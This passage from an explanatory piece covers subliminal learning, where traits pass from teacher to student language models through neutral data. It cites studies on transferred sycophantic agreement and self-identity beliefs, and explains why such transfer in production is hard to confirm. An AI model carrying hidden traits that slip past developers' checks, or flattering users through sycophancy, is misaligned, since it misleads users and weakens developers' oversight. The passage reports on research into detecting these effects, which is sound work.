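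Hu and colleagues cite two works from 2026 as early evidence of similar effects outside purpose-built datasets. Blank, Ying and colleagues report that sycophantic agreement transfers through neutral preference data, and Zhong suggests that a model's belief about which model it is could pass subliminally to another model. Neither title mentions a developer finding the effect in a production run.

The lack of a confirmed case of subliminal learning outside experiments is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a case is hard to prove. If a developer finds an odd preference in a new model, human-written text or ordinary, visible imitation of the teacher could have produced it. The standard proof requires a control student, which is a second model trained on data from a teacher without that preference. Training one is cheap for a 7-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter but very expensive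 for a flagship model.

Developers increasingly have models train their successors. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, which examined this over several generations, traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer would be more likely to notice than the trait itself.
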